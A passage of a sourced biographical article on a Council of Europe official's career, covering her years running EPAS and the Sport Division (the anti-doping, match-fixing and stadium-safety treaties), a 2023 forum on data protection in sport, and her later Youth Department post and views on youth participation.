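Kwasny's predecessor at EPAS, Stanislas Frossard, still held the post on 14 June 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *13th meeting of the Consultative Committee* (2021). In November he told the EPAS Bureau that he would leave on 1 December, after 12 years as Executive Secretary, because he had been elected chair of the Staff Committee, which represents employees. He expected to return after a two-year term, and managers were considering an interim solution, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Bureau of the EPAS Governing Board* (2021).

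The reason for the vacancy is documented, but it is less clear whether Kwasny was the interim solution. The January report calls her the new Executive Secretary, without "acting" or "interim". She also explained that EPAS and the treaty secretariat were coming together to avoid overlapping work, a change that looked permanent. By June 2022 she was Head of the Sport Division as well as Executive Secretary, according to *EPAS celebrates 15th anniversary in Strasbourg* (2022), a news item from the European University Sports Association (EUSA). Her June 2023 biography gives the same two titles.

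Frossard's biography is compatible with Kwasny's, though its wording could suggest that he ran EPAS without a break and that her title was a mistake. The Council of Europe's *Forum on Sport and Human Rights* (2025), the speakers' list for an event that December, describes him as Head of the Sport Division and states that he "has served as Executive Secretary" of EPAS "following its creation in 2007". It also lists him as chair of the Staff Committee from 2021 to 2025, which leaves room for her tenure, and dates his responsibility for the sport treaties only from 2025, when he would have taken over the division she had led.

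Kwasny was still in the post on 21 January 2025, when the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the EPAS Governing Board Bureau* (2025) listed her first among the Secretariat staff. By September she was in the Youth Department. Frossard's return in 2025 probably prompted her move, but this is inferred from the dates, and she may have applied for the youth post for other reasons.

### The three treaties

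The division's oldest treaty still in active use is the Anti-Doping Convention of 1989. States that join it agree to restrict the supply of banned substances, support testing and laboratories, and give public grants only to sports bodies that apply anti-doping rules. A Monitoring Group of member states sends teams to check compliance. In January 2022, Kwasny told the EPAS Bureau that the group had adopted reports on the Netherlands and Russia the previous month.

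She also described a draft recommendation that applied the right to a fair trial, from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, to sport's own disciplinary proceedings against athletes accused of doping. Under the draft, an athlete should have independent investigators and judges, an effective defence and a public hearing, though it also took account of the athlete's private life. The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation unanimously in April 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts Recommendation strengthening respect for human rights*. Kwasny can take only limited credit for it, since the project followed from a 2018 declaration by sports ministers, three years before she arrived.

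The Macolin Convention of 2014, on match-fixing and similar manipulation, requires each state to have a national platform where police, betting regulators and sports organisations can share information about suspicious matches. These platforms work together as the Group of Copenhagen, which had members from more than 30 countries in January 2022. The information they share often concerns named players and gamblers, and the treaty's committee included guidance on data protection among its priorities for 2022–2025.

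The third treaty, the Saint-Denis Convention of 2016, covers football matches and other sports events. It replaces the approach of a 1985 treaty, which concentrated on spectator violence. Organisers and police must now plan for three things together: safety, such as sound stands and clear exits; security against violence and other crime; and service, which means making spectators feel welcome. By January 2022 the convention had 22 parties, and its committee had set up a working group on that year's World Cup in Qatar. States that had joined only the 1985 treaty could attend as observers, and the older treaty's committee had suspended its work to avoid duplication.

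The Council of Europe's staff page *Sport Division*, as it stood in June 2026, lists a secretary and a small team for each treaty. If the structure was similar in Kwasny's time, she supervised the specialists who ran the committees, whereas in data protection she had been the committee's secretary herself.

### Running EPAS

EPAS covers more than the treaties do, including access to sport, gender equality, child protection and the governance of sports bodies. It is a "partial" agreement because only the states that choose to join pay for it, and "enlarged" because countries outside the Council of Europe can join too. Governments sit on its Governing Board, and a Consultative Committee of up to 30 sports organisations advises them.

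Much of the Executive Secretary's work was procedural. When Slovakia wanted to join EPAS in January 2022, it only had to write to the Secretary General, because it was already a member of the Council of Europe. Canada was not a member, so Kwasny's staff had to consult the existing EPAS members, then send the request to a group of ministers' representatives and finally to the Committee of Ministers. She explained these steps to the Bureau in February, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Bureau of the EPAS Governing Board* (2022), and Canada joined on 30 March.

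Money was a recurrent problem. Start to Talk, an initiative against the abuse of children in sport, had designated contacts in only 14 of the 41 EPAS states in February 2022. The ordinary budget covered only part of its costs, so in April Kwasny asked to use up to €30,000 from a special account if no government volunteered funds. The Bureau supported the request, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Bureau of the EPAS Governing Board* (April 2022).

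The April meeting also had to decide how to handle Russia's invasion of Ukraine at a conference of sports ministers in Antalya that October. Russia and Belarus were not on the invitation list. Husting wanted to set aside time for the war, since the Ukrainian minister would certainly raise it. Kwasny thought ministers could discuss it under the planned themes and that the background papers could draw attention to it. One suggestion was to give the second theme, on rethinking sport, a special focus on Ukraine. Husting replied that merging the two might be politically difficult, and pointed to European Union meetings where the Ukrainian minister had made a short statement before the others responded. Kwasny's solution would have kept the programme intact, but Husting probably understood better what ministers would expect.

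By January 2025 she was helping Monaco prepare the ministers' conference planned for November 2026. Monaco was considering children and young people as a theme. Kwasny warned the Bureau not to duplicate other committees' work, such as a text on children's rights in anti-doping already in preparation. She mentioned human rights education through sport as one possible topic, and within eight months her job included human rights education.

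### The 2023 forum on data protection in sport

EPAS's third Forum on Sport and Human Rights, on 30 June 2023, brought Kwasny's old and new fields together. The Council of Europe's speaker list has four panels, all on personal data:

- **Performance data.** The head of FIFPRO, the international footballers' union, was negotiating a charter of players' data rights with FIFA, football's governing body. He sat on the panel with FIFA's own head of data protection.
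- **Transfers across borders.** Speakers from Interpol, the European Union's data protection supervisor and the T-PD's Bureau covered exchanges between countries, including those meant to protect children. For instance, a club hiring a coach from abroad may need to know about a conviction there.
- **Anti-doping.** The subjects included remote testing and the publication of sanctions. One speaker came from the Canadian privacy commissioner's office, which enforces the privacy law that applies to the World Anti-Doping Agency.
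- **Facial recognition and crowd control.** The panel included Walter and an AI specialist from the French data protection authority. The T-PD's guidelines of 2021 had already set strict conditions for the technology.

Two of these panels relate closely to the division's treaties. Applying the Anti-Doping Convention requires states to handle athletes' medical data, and stadium security under the Saint-Denis Convention raises the question of whether to scan every face at the gate.

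Kwasny's former unit had a large part in the event. Boyer and Kimpian each moderated a panel, and her successor Servoz-Gallucci was the other closing speaker. Kwasny's background may well have helped bring the subject to EPAS, but the speaker list does not show who proposed it. The forum also changed its theme from year to year. In November 2022 the theme was free expression and the media, and Kwasny moderated the session on press freedom.

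Her biography for both events ends with "Her sole objective: Championing human rights in and through sport!" The last seven words are the Sport Division's motto, which was still on its staff page after she had left.

### The Youth Department post

Kwasny's full title is Head of the Education, Training and Co-operation Division, according to the Council of Europe's *Provisional list of Conference Participants* (2025), from a meeting of youth ministers in Malta on 8–9 October 2025. This is the organisation's most recent document to give her title, and the EuroDIG session record of May 2026 is consistent with it. Tobias Flessenkemper heads the department. Youth policy, the fund that gives grants to youth organisations, and the two European Youth Centres each have their own head or director, so Kwasny is responsible for the educational programme, not the whole department.

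She described the job to Aktas in a September 2025 interview for DYPALL, a network of local authorities and youth organisations. Her team works in Strasbourg, Budapest and some field offices. It provides non-formal education (organised learning outside schools and universities) through study sessions, training courses and publications. The aim is to help young people take part in democratic life and exercise their rights.

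That November, DYPALL and the Youth Department brought 25 young people from 21 countries to the Strasbourg centre for a week-long study session on how local youth councils can argue their case with the authorities. Aktas helped direct the course, and Kwasny joined the participants briefly.

Aktas published the interview after that session, so Kwasny's answers predate the article and come from her first weeks in the post. According to the introduction, she led data protection work "before moving to its Youth Department", which leaves out her four years in sport. Anyone relying on it would think she left data protection in 2025 instead of 2021.

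### Her views on youth participation

Kwasny was most enthusiastic about co-management, the system dating from 1972 by which governments and young people jointly decide the Youth Department's activities and budget. *Supporting young people and their organisations* (Schlageter, 2025) explains that a committee of 48 government representatives and a council of 30 youth representatives meet as the Joint Council on Youth. A smaller programming committee has eight members from each side.

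She told Aktas that the system "goes far beyond tokenism" and that local authorities should copy it. In her years of work with government committees, including about a decade preparing the T-PD's meetings, she had never before seen a youth delegate chair a meeting. But youth representatives do not have the same power everywhere in the organisation. Formal recommendations to governments, including one from 2025 on young people in rural areas, still come from the Committee of Ministers, where only governments are represented. Kwasny said her department was pressing colleagues in other policy fields to involve young people too.

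Kwasny said the department "didn't wait for me" to start on digital matters, as colleagues had worked for years on online hate speech and training materials. She promised to pay attention to digital literacy, and asked how to ensure that young people's privacy and data protection rights are respected and that young people know how to use them. She did not announce a project on either subject.

Aktas also asked about right-wing extremism and anti-democratic movements among the young. Kwasny answered that partner organisations choose the participants for study sessions, and that they do reach people with challenging or controversial views. "You can't deny someone the right to participate because they hold different opinions," she said. Later in the interview she conceded that grassroots organisations have most influence within their own communities, and that "we're always navigating between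 bubbles". Participation still depends on whom the partners know, and a young person who distrusts such organisations is unlikely to hear of a study session.

The sharpest challenge put to Kwasny was that the Council of Europe can seem detached from local life. She replied that it "is not meant to be a local actor" and cannot be present on the ground across 46 countries. She said it meets young people directly at the two centres and reaches many more through the organisations that represent them. She put part of the problem down to poor visibility, since almost nobody knows, for example, that the Council of Europe is behind the Youth Mobility Card.

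Her reply fairly describes what an international body can do, but visibility is only part of the complaint. People may know who runs a programme and still find that it has little effect on their town. She came closer to an answer when she discussed the revised charter on young people's participation in local and regional life, which her department was working on with the Council of Europe's assembly of local and regional authorities. A youth council could hold its mayor to such a text, but the charter is not binding. When Aktas asked whether anyone would monitor it, Kwasny said this was still "a work in progress".
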